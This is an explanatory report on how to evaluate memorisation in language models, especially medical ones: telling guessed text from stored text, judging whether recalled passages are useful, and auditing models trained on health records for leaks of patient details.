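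Much of the 40% was still in the training data in slightly different form, so we can't conclude that models guess 40% of what they appear to have memorised. The 1% is probably too low, because such a strict filter also removes ordinary phrases from which a model could have learned to guess. The suffixes were also only 25 tokens long, and longer ones should be harder to guess.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could deliberately exploit the gap. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and created up to 2,000 altered copies of each, for example by replacing every other token with a random one. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on the copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. So an evaluator who finds no exact copy of a passage in the training data can't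 conclude that the model guessed it. The search has to include near-duplicates, which for hospital notes include earlier versions and paragraphs that staff copied from one note to the next.

Another check needs less compute because it tests the same model on different text. The evaluator sets aside some notes from the same hospital before training and later runs the extraction test on both sets. If the model completes 12% of the training notes and 9% of the unseen ones, most of the matches probably come from the hospital's style. The two sets must not share patients or copied paragraphs, because the model would then have seen some of the held-out content during training.

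### Sorting matches by their cause

Other researchers have tried to infer from the matches themselves how a model came to produce them. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. They used every sequence for which a model could produce the next 32 tokens exactly from the first 32, and divided these matches into three groups:

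- **Recitation:** the training data contain at least six copies of the sequence. Typical examples are software licences, religious texts and standard wording from web pages.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows a simple template, either repeating ("Go Go Go") or counting upwards. A model could produce it without ever having seen it.
- **Recollection:** everything else, meaning text that is neither common nor an obvious template.

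Recitation made up the majority of matches at every model size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of matches in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Larger models also had more matches in total, so the number of recollected sequences grew even faster than their share. Reconstruction hardly changed with size, presumably because even a small model can easily continue a simple pattern.

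For medical text, recollection would be the most worrying group because it could include a patient's history that appears only once, whereas a disclaimer repeated on hundreds of pages belongs under recitation. However, the group is hard to interpret. Prashanth and colleagues found that much of the recollected prose was legal or religious text, which one would expect to be common. They suspect that these are slightly different translations or numberings of the same passages, which a count of exact copies would miss.

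In *Guess or Recall?* (2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether these groups correspond to different processes inside the model. They used attention weights, the numbers that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a given one. The weights for a 64-token sequence form a 64 by 64 grid, which can be treated like an image. The researchers trained small image classifiers to predict a sequence's group from its grid. If a scheme separates different processes, a classifier should be able to learn it.

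They scored each scheme by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the sequences given a label that really belong to that group. Recall, in the statistical sense, is the share of the group that received the label. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result is high only if both are. The recollection group shows how this works. The test included 144,000 predictions for recollected sequences. The classifiers used the label 153,012 times and were right 96,014 times, which gives a precision of 62.7%, a recall of 66.7% and an F1 of 64.7%. This was the lowest score of any group in the scheme. The classifiers mistook more than 25,000 of the recollected sequences for reconstruction.

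Dentan and colleagues compared 54 schemes, and the best one sorted text into three groups: guessed, recalled and not memorised. A memorised sequence counts as guessed if it follows a simple template or if the suffix shares about half its wording with the prefix. All other memorised sequences count as recalled. The lowest F1 in this scheme was 89.0%. Part of the improvement over the older scheme comes from having three groups instead of four, because random labelling would score 33% rather than 25%. The difference is still large on a scale where random labelling scores zero and perfect labelling 100%, with about 53% for the older scheme and 84% for the new one.

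The researchers say that a "significant proportion" of the extractable sequences were guessed, but they give no percentage. Readers can't calculate one from the test results, because the researchers deliberately used equal numbers from each group. Estimating the share of guessed matches for a particular model requires applying the rule to a random sample of that model's matches.

The attention patterns do give some idea of how the two groups differ. For guessed sequences, the informative weights were mainly in the model's early layers and linked the suffix to similar wording in the prefix. For recalled sequences, they were in the last layers and linked each token to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers switched off attention in the highest layers, which reduced verbatim memorisation without much damage to the model's general performance.

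This evidence is a limited test of storage. The rule for guessed text depends on wording shared by the prefix and suffix, and such repetition shows up in attention weights whether or not the model has stored the passage. The classifiers' success may therefore partly reflect how the researchers defined the group. The study covered only the Pythia family, left out the other main component of each layer, and did not alter the weights to see whether the output changed. A high F1 shows that the groups look different inside these models, but only an experiment like the one by Liu and colleagues can directly test whether a model would have produced a particular guessed sequence without training on it.

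### Recording the result for each passage

For a labelled sample, the evaluator can combine the probability of each suffix under the tested model and the baseline with a search for near-duplicates. The following figures are invented, and each suffix has fifty tokens:

| Passage | Medical model | Baseline | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarvolin instruction | 0.31 | 0.00001 | Stored |
| A numbered list of chapters | 0.97 | 0.94 | Guessable |
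| A disclaimer from a public website | 0.99 | 0.60 | Stored, probably by both models |
| A standard paragraph from a hospital note | 0.40 | 0.0001 | Undecided |

A baseline model can give a passage a high probability either because the passage is predictable or because the baseline also trained on it. Both models can continue the chapter list because it follows a pattern. The disclaimer follows no pattern, yet the baseline gave it a probability of 0.60, which is an average of about 0.99 for each correct token. That is hard to explain unless the baseline had also trained on the disclaimer, so subtracting the baseline's result would hide the medical model's memorisation of it.

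It is still unclear whether the hospital paragraph was stored or guessed, because the medical model could have learned its wording from thousands of similar notes. A test on unseen notes may resolve this. If it doesn't, the evaluator should report the paragraph separately and treat it as stored when deciding whether the model is safe to release. Mistaking a guess for a stored note leads to some extra checking, while the opposite mistake could expose a patient's private information.

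## Telling useful recall from boilerplate

Once an evaluator has good evidence that a model stored a passage, the evaluator next decides whether the passage is useful to the people who will read it. It is safer to judge this by what a reader could do with the passage than by how often the text is repeated. Many documents share the safety warning for a common drug, which is still useful, and a sentence that occurs only once may be useless.

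### Five tests for a stored passage

A labeller can ask five questions about each passage:

1. Is it accurate? This takes two comparisons, one between the output and the original text and one between the original text and the facts. A fifty-token match settles only the first, and only for those fifty tokens.
2. Is it current? The labeller looks for a later version and notes the date of the check.
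3. Does it answer a need? The labeller tries to think of a question from one of the model's intended users to which the passage would be a good answer.
4. Can the labeller name its source? Without a source, nobody can check the passage.
5. Does the exact wording matter? If it does, a single changed word may be an error. If it doesn't, a good paraphrase is worth as much as a perfect copy.

Here is how six kinds of passage come out:

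| Passage | Accurate and current? | Who needs it? | Source | Does exact wording matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug instruction | Check against the latest label | Doctors and patients | The drug's label | For the dose, the timing and any "not" |
| WikiDoc disclaimer | True only of WikiDoc's own pages | Almost nobody | WikiDoc, which the text names | No |
| Software licence | Check the name and version | Programmers who reuse code | The licence's publisher | Yes |
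| Contract clause | Check against current law | Lawyers drafting a contract | Often unclear, because many contracts share it | Yes |
| Verse of scripture | Check against a named edition or translation | Anyone who wants to quote it | Book, chapter and verse | Yes |
| Bibliographic reference | Check every detail in a catalogue | Anyone looking for the work | The work itself | For names, title and numbers |

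For a model that advises doctors, the drug instruction is beneficial if it matches the latest label, and so is a correct reference to a medical paper. The licence, the contract clause and the verse are uninformative in that model because its users don't need them. In a programming assistant, the licence would be beneficial, because anyone who redistributes code under the widely used MIT licence must include the exact text of the licence.

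Li and colleagues class the WikiDoc disclaimer as uninformative. It states that the site is not a tool for delivering healthcare, and that its drug pages draw on official package inserts, material from the US National Library of Medicine and practice guidelines. Visitors to WikiDoc may well want to know this, but a model can attach the disclaimer to a paragraph that came from somewhere else. The disclaimer is then inaccurate as well as unneeded, because it describes the wrong source.

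### Useful boilerplate

The smaller Meditron also reproduced part of a warning that "careful inquiry should be made" about earlier allergic reactions to cefepime, an antibiotic. Labels for related antibiotics carry almost the same sentence, so it is boilerplate if judged by repetition alone. But a doctor who follows it can prevent a dangerous reaction. Li and colleagues classified it as guidance on patient care, separately from the disclaimers.

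*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) lists medical warnings, standard legal clauses and sacred texts among the cases where an application may need exact reproduction. Some laws prescribe the wording of a notice, and in those cases even a well-written paraphrase is worse than the boilerplate.

A labeller should therefore decide whether a passage answers a need before considering how often it is repeated. Standard text counts as beneficial if it is accurate, current and answers a need, and as uninformative only if it answers no need. Without this rule, the cefepime warning would get both labels, and a developer who removed duplicates because of the "uninformative" label might weaken the model's recall of the warning.

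The usefulness of recall also depends on whether the model has to supply the text. A hospital that must show a disclaimer under every answer doesn't need a model that has memorised it, because ordinary software can add the disclaimer with no risk of a wrong word.

### When one word is wrong

Measures of overlap treat all words alike, so a 50-word dosage paragraph with "four tablets" in place of "two tablets" still scores 98%. Leaving out a single word can also reverse the meaning, as when an English Bible printed in 1631 included the commandment "Thou shalt commit adultery". A labeller therefore has to check each word that carries the meaning, especially numbers, units, names and negations. If one of them is wrong, the output is misleading, and the error is harder to notice because the rest matches the original.

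With scripture, a wrong word can also turn one genuine passage into another. *Muslim* (2026) describes an Arabic voice assistant for Islamic texts, including a program that checks users' recitations against the Qur'an. The program handled 122 of 124 test cases correctly. In both failures, a single substituted word made the recitation exactly match a different verse. In standardised spelling, about 1,030 of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses (16.5%) share their first four words with at least one other verse, so the assistant asks the user to continue instead of guessing.

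The program doesn't use a language model, but the ambiguity affects language models too because it is in the text itself. An evaluator who tests recall of scripture with very short prefixes may get a perfect recitation of the wrong verse and record it as a failure of memory.

Models can also pair a genuine quotation with the wrong reference. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tests for this by showing a model an image of an English quotation from the Qur'an with a chapter and verse number, and asking whether the two match. In the invalid items, the quotation is genuine but comes from another verse. Some images have decorative borders or official-looking headers, which are unrelated to whether the reference is correct.

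Evidence on how well models recall scripture is mixed. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) lists an exact quotation from Deuteronomy, in the King James translation, among the sequences that several models had strongly memorised. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) cites research in which some models, particularly open-source ones, invented Qur'anic verses to justify their answers. Accurate recall of one famous passage therefore doesn't guarantee accurate recall of another. Comparable figures for statutes, licences and contract clauses are hard to find, so a labeller generally has to compare such text with the original.

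### How often recalled references are right

Bibliographic references are easier to study because each detail is either right or wrong and anyone can look it up. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. Niimi looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar and found that 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one wrong detail, and 17 matched no paper.

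Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its reference appeared in the training data. For references to real papers, the similarity between the model's version and the true one rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Niimi puts the start of the shift from invention to recall at about 90 citations, and concludes that the model has memorised references to papers with more than 1,248 citations nearly word for word.

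The higher threshold of 1,248 citations doesn't guarantee a correct reference, because it is only the lowest count in a cluster of near-perfect ones. One of Niimi's examples is a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (supplying a model with documents it can draw on) that had 12,218 citations. GPT-4.1 gave the title and first six authors correctly but got the last author, year, journal, volume and page numbers wrong. The reference still had a similarity score of 0.816 out of 1.

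The group averages also need to be read with caution. Niimi gave each reference two points if it was correct, one if it was partly wrong and none if the paper didn't exist. The average was 1.24 for papers above the median of 818 citations and 0.73 for the rest. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so all 17 invented references presumably fall in the lower group. Without them, that group's average would be about 1.09.

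The averages are consistent with a higher-citation group of 49 references that scored 61 points in total. If all 49 papers exist, 12 references were completely correct and 37 contained an error. A high citation count is therefore a good sign that the paper exists, but the reference may still get its details wrong.

Among the partly wrong references, titles and first authors started to become more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. The result for titles is partly due to the method, because Niimi relied mainly on the title to decide whether a paper existed. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which collected about 12,000 references from each model it tested, likewise found that authors were the least accurate field in every model.

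The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates when a topic was popular instead of recalling the date. More simply, the prompt may have led the model to recent years, since it asked for recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints beside the true reference, the model gave the year as 2023.

Other studies report very different error rates. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 13 models in which the rate of hallucinated references ranged from 14% to 95%. In *GhostCite* (2026), the rate was 27.61% for references dated 2000 and 98.75% for those dated 2025. Newer papers have had less time to spread through the training data, and the newest may have appeared after a model's training ended.

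*GhostCite* also suggests a simple check, which is to run the same request several times. Valid references came back more consistently than invented ones, with average stability scores of up to 0.58 and 0.23 respectively. Asking a model whether a reference is real seems less helpful. Three of the models judged only 47 to 56 out of 100 references correctly, when half were valid. Neither check replaces looking up the reference, since a model can repeat the same wrong detail every time.

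A labeller should treat an invented reference differently from a real one with errors. An invented reference isn't a stored passage, even if the model assembled it from stored names and titles, so it falls outside the classification. A real reference with the wrong page numbers may still meet a reader's need, because a title and first author are usually enough to find the paper, but it will mislead anyone who copies it into a bibliography without checking it.

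### Recall of superseded guidelines

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) also measured how often models give outdated medical answers. It used 512 questions whose answers had changed between editions of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but the 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk. Eight models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and they gave the outdated answer to between 32.0% and 40.6% of the questions.

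These rates are weak evidence that the models had memorised old conclusions. With three possible answers, random guessing would produce the outdated one a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would produce it for 237 of the 512 questions, or 46%. The researchers' search of the training data behind OLMo 2, an open model, is stronger evidence. Titles of older reviews appeared there more often than titles of newer ones, so the model had more opportunities to memorise the older conclusions.

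*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a better design. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.69% of the time, the superseded one 15.05% and the two wrong answers together 2.87%. It therefore chose the superseded recommendation about five times as often as the two wrong answers combined, whereas with random errors it would have chosen it half as often. GPT-5 seems to have learned a good deal of old advice, although the old advice may also have been more plausible than the invented alternatives. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the model stored the old wording.

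When the researchers changed the year in each question so that it asked for the earlier guideline's advice, the models' accuracy fell to between about a quarter and a half of its level for current guidelines. Someone reviewing a prescription from 2015 therefore can't count on a model to recall what the guideline recommended that year. A superseded recommendation that a labeller finds in the output is useful to such a reader only if the model also gives its date.

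Supplying the new guideline helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 real guideline revisions, giving them the earlier recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline each time. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers but included all of it in only 77.9%. Two clinicians read 300 answers and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong.

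Memorised advice is probably not the main cause of these failures. In the tests of Qwen3-4B, a small model, 41.5% of answers failed to include the whole revision, but only 5.9% kept outdated content, which could have come from the old recommendation in the prompt. The results still give evaluators a reason not to overlook an outdated passage just because the prompt will contain the current guideline.

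### Whether learning requires memorisation

Memorised text might also be useful without anyone reading it, if storing it makes the model better at its task. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a model has to memorise rare cases in order to learn them. The argument is about classification, in which a model assigns a label to each example, such as a diagnosis to a description of symptoms. Feldman measures how far a model has memorised the label of one training example by a difference between two probabilities:

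memorisation = P(correct label after training with the example) − P(correct label after training without it)

Suppose a model's probability of giving the right diagnosis for a beekeeper with heart failure is 0.95 if the case was in its training data and 0.10 if it wasn't. The difference is 0.85, so the model has largely memorised the diagnosis.

Feldman assumes that the data consist of many groups of similar cases, most of them rare. In a large set of patient records, many groups will then appear exactly once. Some of these single cases belong to uncommon groups that will turn up again among future patients, while others are flukes that will practically never recur. With only one example of each, no learning method can tell them apart. A model that ignores single cases will misdiagnose the uncommon ones when they return, while memorising the flukes barely reduces its accuracy, so the best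 strategy is to memorise them all, useful or not.

In one of Feldman's examples, there are 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of each group is proportional to one divided by its rank. About 17% of the training examples, or 8,500, are the only one from their group. Each single case that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. If there are ten equally common labels, a model that guesses will get about nine in ten of the single cases wrong, or 7,650. The added error is then

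7,650 × 0.47 / 50,000 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. Since the best possible error in this example is about 15%, a model that doesn't memorise single cases makes nearly half as many errors again.

The result depends on Feldman's assumption that rare groups together make up a substantial share of future cases. The label of a rare case must also be hard to work out from the other data, so the argument would fail if a model could predict Tarvolin's effect on the heart from what it had learned about similar drugs. Learning one case must help with others in the same group, and the recorded label must be more likely to be right than any alternative. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

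For anyone sorting passages, an even more important limit is that the theorem concerns labels. To diagnose the next patient with the same reaction, a model has to retain the link between Tarvolin and heart failure, but not the beekeeper's village or the wording of the report. The theorem also gives no reason to memorise a disclaimer, since disclaimers are common rather than rare.

An evaluator also cannot conclude that a passage helped a model just because the model memorised it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, point out that models probably memorise all rare examples, including mislabelled and worthless ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) attributes more benefit to the useful ones than Feldman does, arguing that they can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

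Memorising more than ordinary training produces seems to bring little benefit. Zhang and Emami added a term to the training objective that rewards near-certain predictions of the training text, and varied the strength of this reward across otherwise identical models. For each of five sets of questions, they put 50 questions and answers into the training data and held back 950. As the reward increased, accuracy rose on the 50 but hardly changed on the 950. This doesn't contradict Feldman, because the experiment never reduced memorisation below its usual level.

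### What a model loses without its memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried to reduce memorisation below its usual level by editing the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 after training.

The method depends on curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its parameters change slightly in a particular direction. Some directions matter for many different inputs, so their curvature remains high when averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that matter only for a few memorised passages have high curvature on those passages but little elsewhere, so their average is low. The researchers estimated the averages from about 20 million tokens and removed low-curvature components from three of the model's layers.

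Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a test set of memorised training passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. The researchers then compared its scores on other tasks with those of the original model:

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
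| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% relative to the original model for naming the head of a company, but changed little for naming a country's largest city. This fits Feldman's view that rare cases depend most on memorisation.

The losses in mathematics are harder to interpret. In one problem about flocks of sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say it may have lost memorised sums, or precise machinery for calculation that few other tasks use. The same doubt applies to facts, because a lower score shows only that a task relied on the removed components, which may have held more than memorised passages. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, although the scores for logical reasoning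 suggest that the general damage was small.

For a medical developer, the most relevant result is that the edited model lost up to a quarter of its score on factual questions it had to answer from memory, but very little when it had a text to work from. OLMo 2 isn't a medical model, but if the result carries over, a hospital that supplies the current guideline with each question has less need for a model that has memorised guidelines. A user who wants exact quotations would be worse off, because the edit reduced the share of historical quotations the model could complete from 99.9% to 16.1%, and the method can't spare the ones people want to quote.

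### Useful to a reader or useful in training

A passage can be useful in training but harmful to show to a reader. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on hospital records, the share of patients for whom its first diagnosis was correct rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. Even so, the model should not repeat a patient's history to a reader, and the improvement doesn't show that it had to store any record word for word. By contrast, a programmer needs the exact text of the MIT licence, but memorising it is unlikely to make a model better at writing code.

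Li and colleagues combine usefulness to a reader with usefulness in training when they count knowledge gained in fine-tuning as beneficial memorisation. Passage labels should keep the two separate because they require different evidence. A labeller can judge a passage's usefulness to a reader from the passage, its source and the model's intended use. Measuring its usefulness in training requires comparing a model trained with the passage to one trained without it. The beneficial label should therefore depend only on the reader's needs.

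A developer who suspects that harmful passages improve a model's performance could test this separately by training one small model on full case reports like the beekeeper's and another on summaries without the identifying details. If both models do equally well on new patients with rare reactions, the identifying details did not help in training either.

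## Judging personal and clinical information

An accurate and useful passage can still expose the person it describes, so the evaluator has to judge that risk separately. In the usual search for personal details, an automatic detector marks names, dates and similar items in the model's output, a researcher checks each marked item against the source record, and someone then reads a sample of outputs for anything the detector missed. The resulting count is a poor measure of harm by itself, because some details don't identify anyone and others may have come from the prompt.

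### The search for patient details

Li and colleagues used a detector to search for protected health information (PHI) in 10,000 outputs of the Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned on hospital records, one output for each training record. They defined PHI as the 18 kinds of identifier in US privacy rules plus details that can identify a patient indirectly, such as profession and the names of hospitals and clinicians. The detector had an F1 score above 95.6% on a benchmark with the same categories. It found 3,192 items that the researchers could confirm in the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

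Checking the detector's hits removes false alarms but can't recover what it missed. The researchers therefore read 200 outputs, chosen at random from those with a ROUGE-L score above 0.2. They found 30 more items of PHI (23 genders, 5 dates or ages and 2 locations) and 98 sensitive details that they placed outside the standard definition:

- 36 details of treatment, made up of 29 laboratory findings and 7 medications
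- 34 mentions of family, of which 32 recorded who had given the medical history and 2 described a family trauma
- 19 histories of alcohol use, drug use or similar
- 9 details of hospitals or physicians

The last group seems misplaced, since the researchers' own definition of PHI includes the names of hospitals and clinicians.

The detector found 3,192 items in 10,000 outputs, or about 64 per 200. If the 200 reviewed outputs were typical, it found roughly 64 of their 94 items, or 68%. Most of the uncertainty comes from deciding what counts as PHI. Leaving out the genders raises the figure to 64 of 71, or 90%, and then adding the nine hospital and physician details lowers it to 80%. The true figures are probably higher, because the reviewed outputs overlapped more than usual with the records, so the detector should have found more than 64 items in them.

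### Which details are identifiers

One way to de-identify health data under the US privacy rule is to remove the 18 kinds of identifier. The list, which UC Davis Health reproduces, covers the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), nobody has to remove the names of physicians or other staff. This is how the items in the medical study compare with the list:

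| Kind of item | Found by the detector | Found only by reading 200 outputs | On the US list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or age | 2,212 | 5 | Exact dates about a patient are, but ages only above 89 |
| Name | 901 | 0 | Patients' and relatives' names are, but physicians' names needn't be removed |
| Location | 79 | 2 | Places smaller than a state are, with an exception for some shortened postcodes |
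| Gender | 0 | 23 | No |

Dates and ages make up 69% of the detector's total of 3,192 items. The paper doesn't separate dates from ages, or patients' names from doctors', so readers can't work out how many of the items are on the US list. The paper's examples, in which invented details replace the real ones, include a 90-year-old patient, whose age is on the list, and an 80-year-old, whose age isn't. The sample name belongs to a doctor who signed a report.

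Of the 30 items the detector missed, 23 are genders, which aren't identifiers under the US rule. However, a gender becomes part of a patient's protected information when it appears beside the patient's name. Removing every identifier the rule lists isn't always enough, because the rule also requires that the organisation not know of a way to identify someone from what remains.

The count may also include details that the model copied from its prompt. If a prefix begins "An 80-year-old woman presents with chest pain" and the model's continuation includes "this 80-year-old woman", the detector marks the age, a reviewer confirms it in the record, and the count goes up, although the model only had to copy the prompt. Dates carry the same risk, because each record in the study included the date of the patient's history. In their account of the method, Li and colleagues describe checking the items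 against the records but don't mention excluding those already in the prompt.

A model can also match the record by guessing. If it writes "he" or "she" at random, it will be right about half the time. The researchers report no PHI count for the model before fine-tuning or for patients it had never seen, so the number of guessed items is unknown. An evaluator can avoid both problems by deleting items that appear in the prompt and running the same search on patients outside the training data.

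### Counting items or asking what someone could learn

One invented output reads, "Chest X-ray of 3 March 2021, compared with 9 January 2021. No acute findings. Signed, Dr Maria Olsen." A stranger couldn't tell who the patient was, even though the text contains two dates and a doctor's name. Another invented output reads, "The state's only female lighthouse keeper has started treatment for alcohol dependence." It contains nothing on the US list, but anyone who has heard of the lighthouse keeper would learn about her treatment.

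For each output, an evaluator should ask who could identify the person it describes, and what they would learn that they didn't already know. The answers often differ between items that count equally in a total. For example, the 98 sensitive details in the medical study include both "The daughter provided medical history" and a history of drug use. The first reveals little even beside a patient's name, but the second, beside the same name, could lead to the patient losing a job.

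The total also doesn't show how many people are affected. About 3,200 items could come from 3,200 patients with one item each or from 320 patients with ten each. The second case is probably worse for those patients, because several details together identify someone more easily than one. A more informative figure would be the number of patients for whom the model produced both an identifying detail and a private fact.

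### Six tests for models of health records

A medical model that gives the correct diagnosis for a named patient may not have memorised it, because such models are supposed to infer diagnoses. In an example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. It shouldn't suggest tuberculosis merely because the training data records that the patient had it, when the prompt describes a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain.

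Their tests are for models trained on structured records, which are sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results. The researchers applied them to EHRMamba2, which they trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records. They varied how much an attacker knows, from nothing, through the patient's age, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. The six tests work as follows:

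1. **Reconstructing a record.** The model continues a patient's record, and the tester measures how close the next 100 codes are to the real ones, allowing for similar drugs and for timing.
2. **Revealing a sensitive diagnosis.** The tester removes any code directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt, generates many continuations and flags the patient if the diagnosis appears in more than 30% of them.
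3. **Reading the model's internal representation.** The tester trains a separate classifier to predict the diagnosis from the numbers with which the model represents the record.
4. **Detecting membership.** The tester checks whether the model is more confident about records it trained on, which could reveal that a patient's data were in the training set.
5. **Changing a personal detail.** For a patient flagged in the second test, the tester changes something such as the age and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. If the diagnosis disappears, the researchers take this as a sign that the model memorised the individual.
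6. **Checking vulnerable groups.** The tester repeats the search for patients who are easy to identify, such as those with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data.

The first test confirmed that more codes in the prompt led to closer reconstructions. But the closest reconstructions were of short records full of routine blood tests, mostly with normal results, so they were among the least harmful. The third and fourth tests found little or nothing.

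The results of the second test use a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the diagnosis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Diagnosis | AUROC from age alone | AUROC from 50 codes | Patients flagged with 50 codes | Share of flagged patients who had the diagnosis |
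|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental illness | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

Prompts that gave only a patient's age produced no flags. Memorisation would explain why flags rose with longer prompts, but so would a competent model drawing on more medical evidence. In one flagged case, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as reasonable inference. They are more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. That could also be inference, since heavy drinking is a common cause of falls.

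The fifth test is meant to settle such cases. In one example of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model kept predicting the diagnosis when the researchers changed the patient's age slightly, which suggests that it relied on general patterns. They also checked the test on a toy model with a planted rule that a sequence beginning with 0 and 1 always led to the rare digit 9. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs containing a 9 from 100% to about 2.5%.

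The test is harder to interpret on real records than on the toy model because a prediction may change with age for valid medical reasons, as the prediction of alcohol abuse did for much older patients. The test can also miss memorisation if the model identifies a patient from an unusual combination of other codes, so that altering the age doesn't affect the prediction.

In the sixth test, two rare codes, for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, led the model to predict a sensitive condition. Both codes are already sensitive diagnoses, so an attacker who knew one would hardly need the model. The second test flagged no patients aged 85 or over. Overall, the study gives evaluators a good set of checks but little evidence that this model memorised individual patients.

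### A common diagnosis and a rare one

Suppose the training data include a 52-year-old man with raised blood sugar, high blood pressure and a knee operation. His record also lists type 2 diabetes, which is common, and acute porphyria, a rare inherited disorder. The evaluator removes both diagnoses from the prompt and generates many continuations. The figures below are invented:

| How often the model outputs the diagnosis | Type 2 diabetes | Acute porphyria |
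|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 40% | 5% |
| Age changed from 52 to 53 | 40% | 0.2% |
| Model trained without this patient | 39% | 0.01% |

The model almost certainly inferred the diabetes from the patient's raised blood sugar. It predicts diabetes just as often when the patient is a year older, and a model that was not trained on this record predicts it nearly as often. Nothing in the prompt suggests porphyria, and training on this record made that diagnosis 500 times as likely to appear. Porphyria also disappears from the output when the patient is a year older, and there is no medical reason why it should. The evaluator should conclude that the model memorised the link between this patient and porphyria.

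A threshold of 30% would flag the diabetes and miss the porphyria. It is therefore safer to compare each prediction with a baseline, such as the result for similar patients who were never in the training data, than to use the same threshold for every diagnosis.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, compared a model's output for patients it had trained on with its output for patients it hadn't. They trained a small model on the records of 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, then prompted it with the shortest opening of a patient's record that distinguished that patient from everyone else in the training data. For patients with depression, the model at its best stage of training produced the diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for those it had trained on and 16.8% for the others, so training on a patient's record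 gave it no measurable advantage. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because the prompts were short and the diagnosis often came too late in the record for the model to reach it.

The researchers also trained a second model on records that each ended with a random label, A or B, which medical knowledge cannot predict. The model recovered the label with an AUROC of 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for other patients. This is weak but clear evidence of memorisation across the group, although it doesn't show that an attacker could learn any particular patient's diagnosis. A model that they deliberately overtrained on only 1,000 patients scored 1.000, which confirms that the test can detect strong memorisation.

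### What an attacker already knows

A test that prompts a model with the opening of a patient's note assumes that the attacker already has part of the note. Few people do, but many have seen an appointment reminder. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could learn from a model with each kind of information. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model, on 378,035 notes from family doctors, with the patients' identities left in. They then tested whether the model revealed six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and abortion, and compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it.

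| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC for patients in the training data | Difference from other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Public details, such as age and occupation | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Public details and name | 0.568 | +0.020 |
| Public details, name and some medications | 0.593 | +0.024 |
| Name, date of birth and details of the latest appointment | 0.739 | +0.223 |

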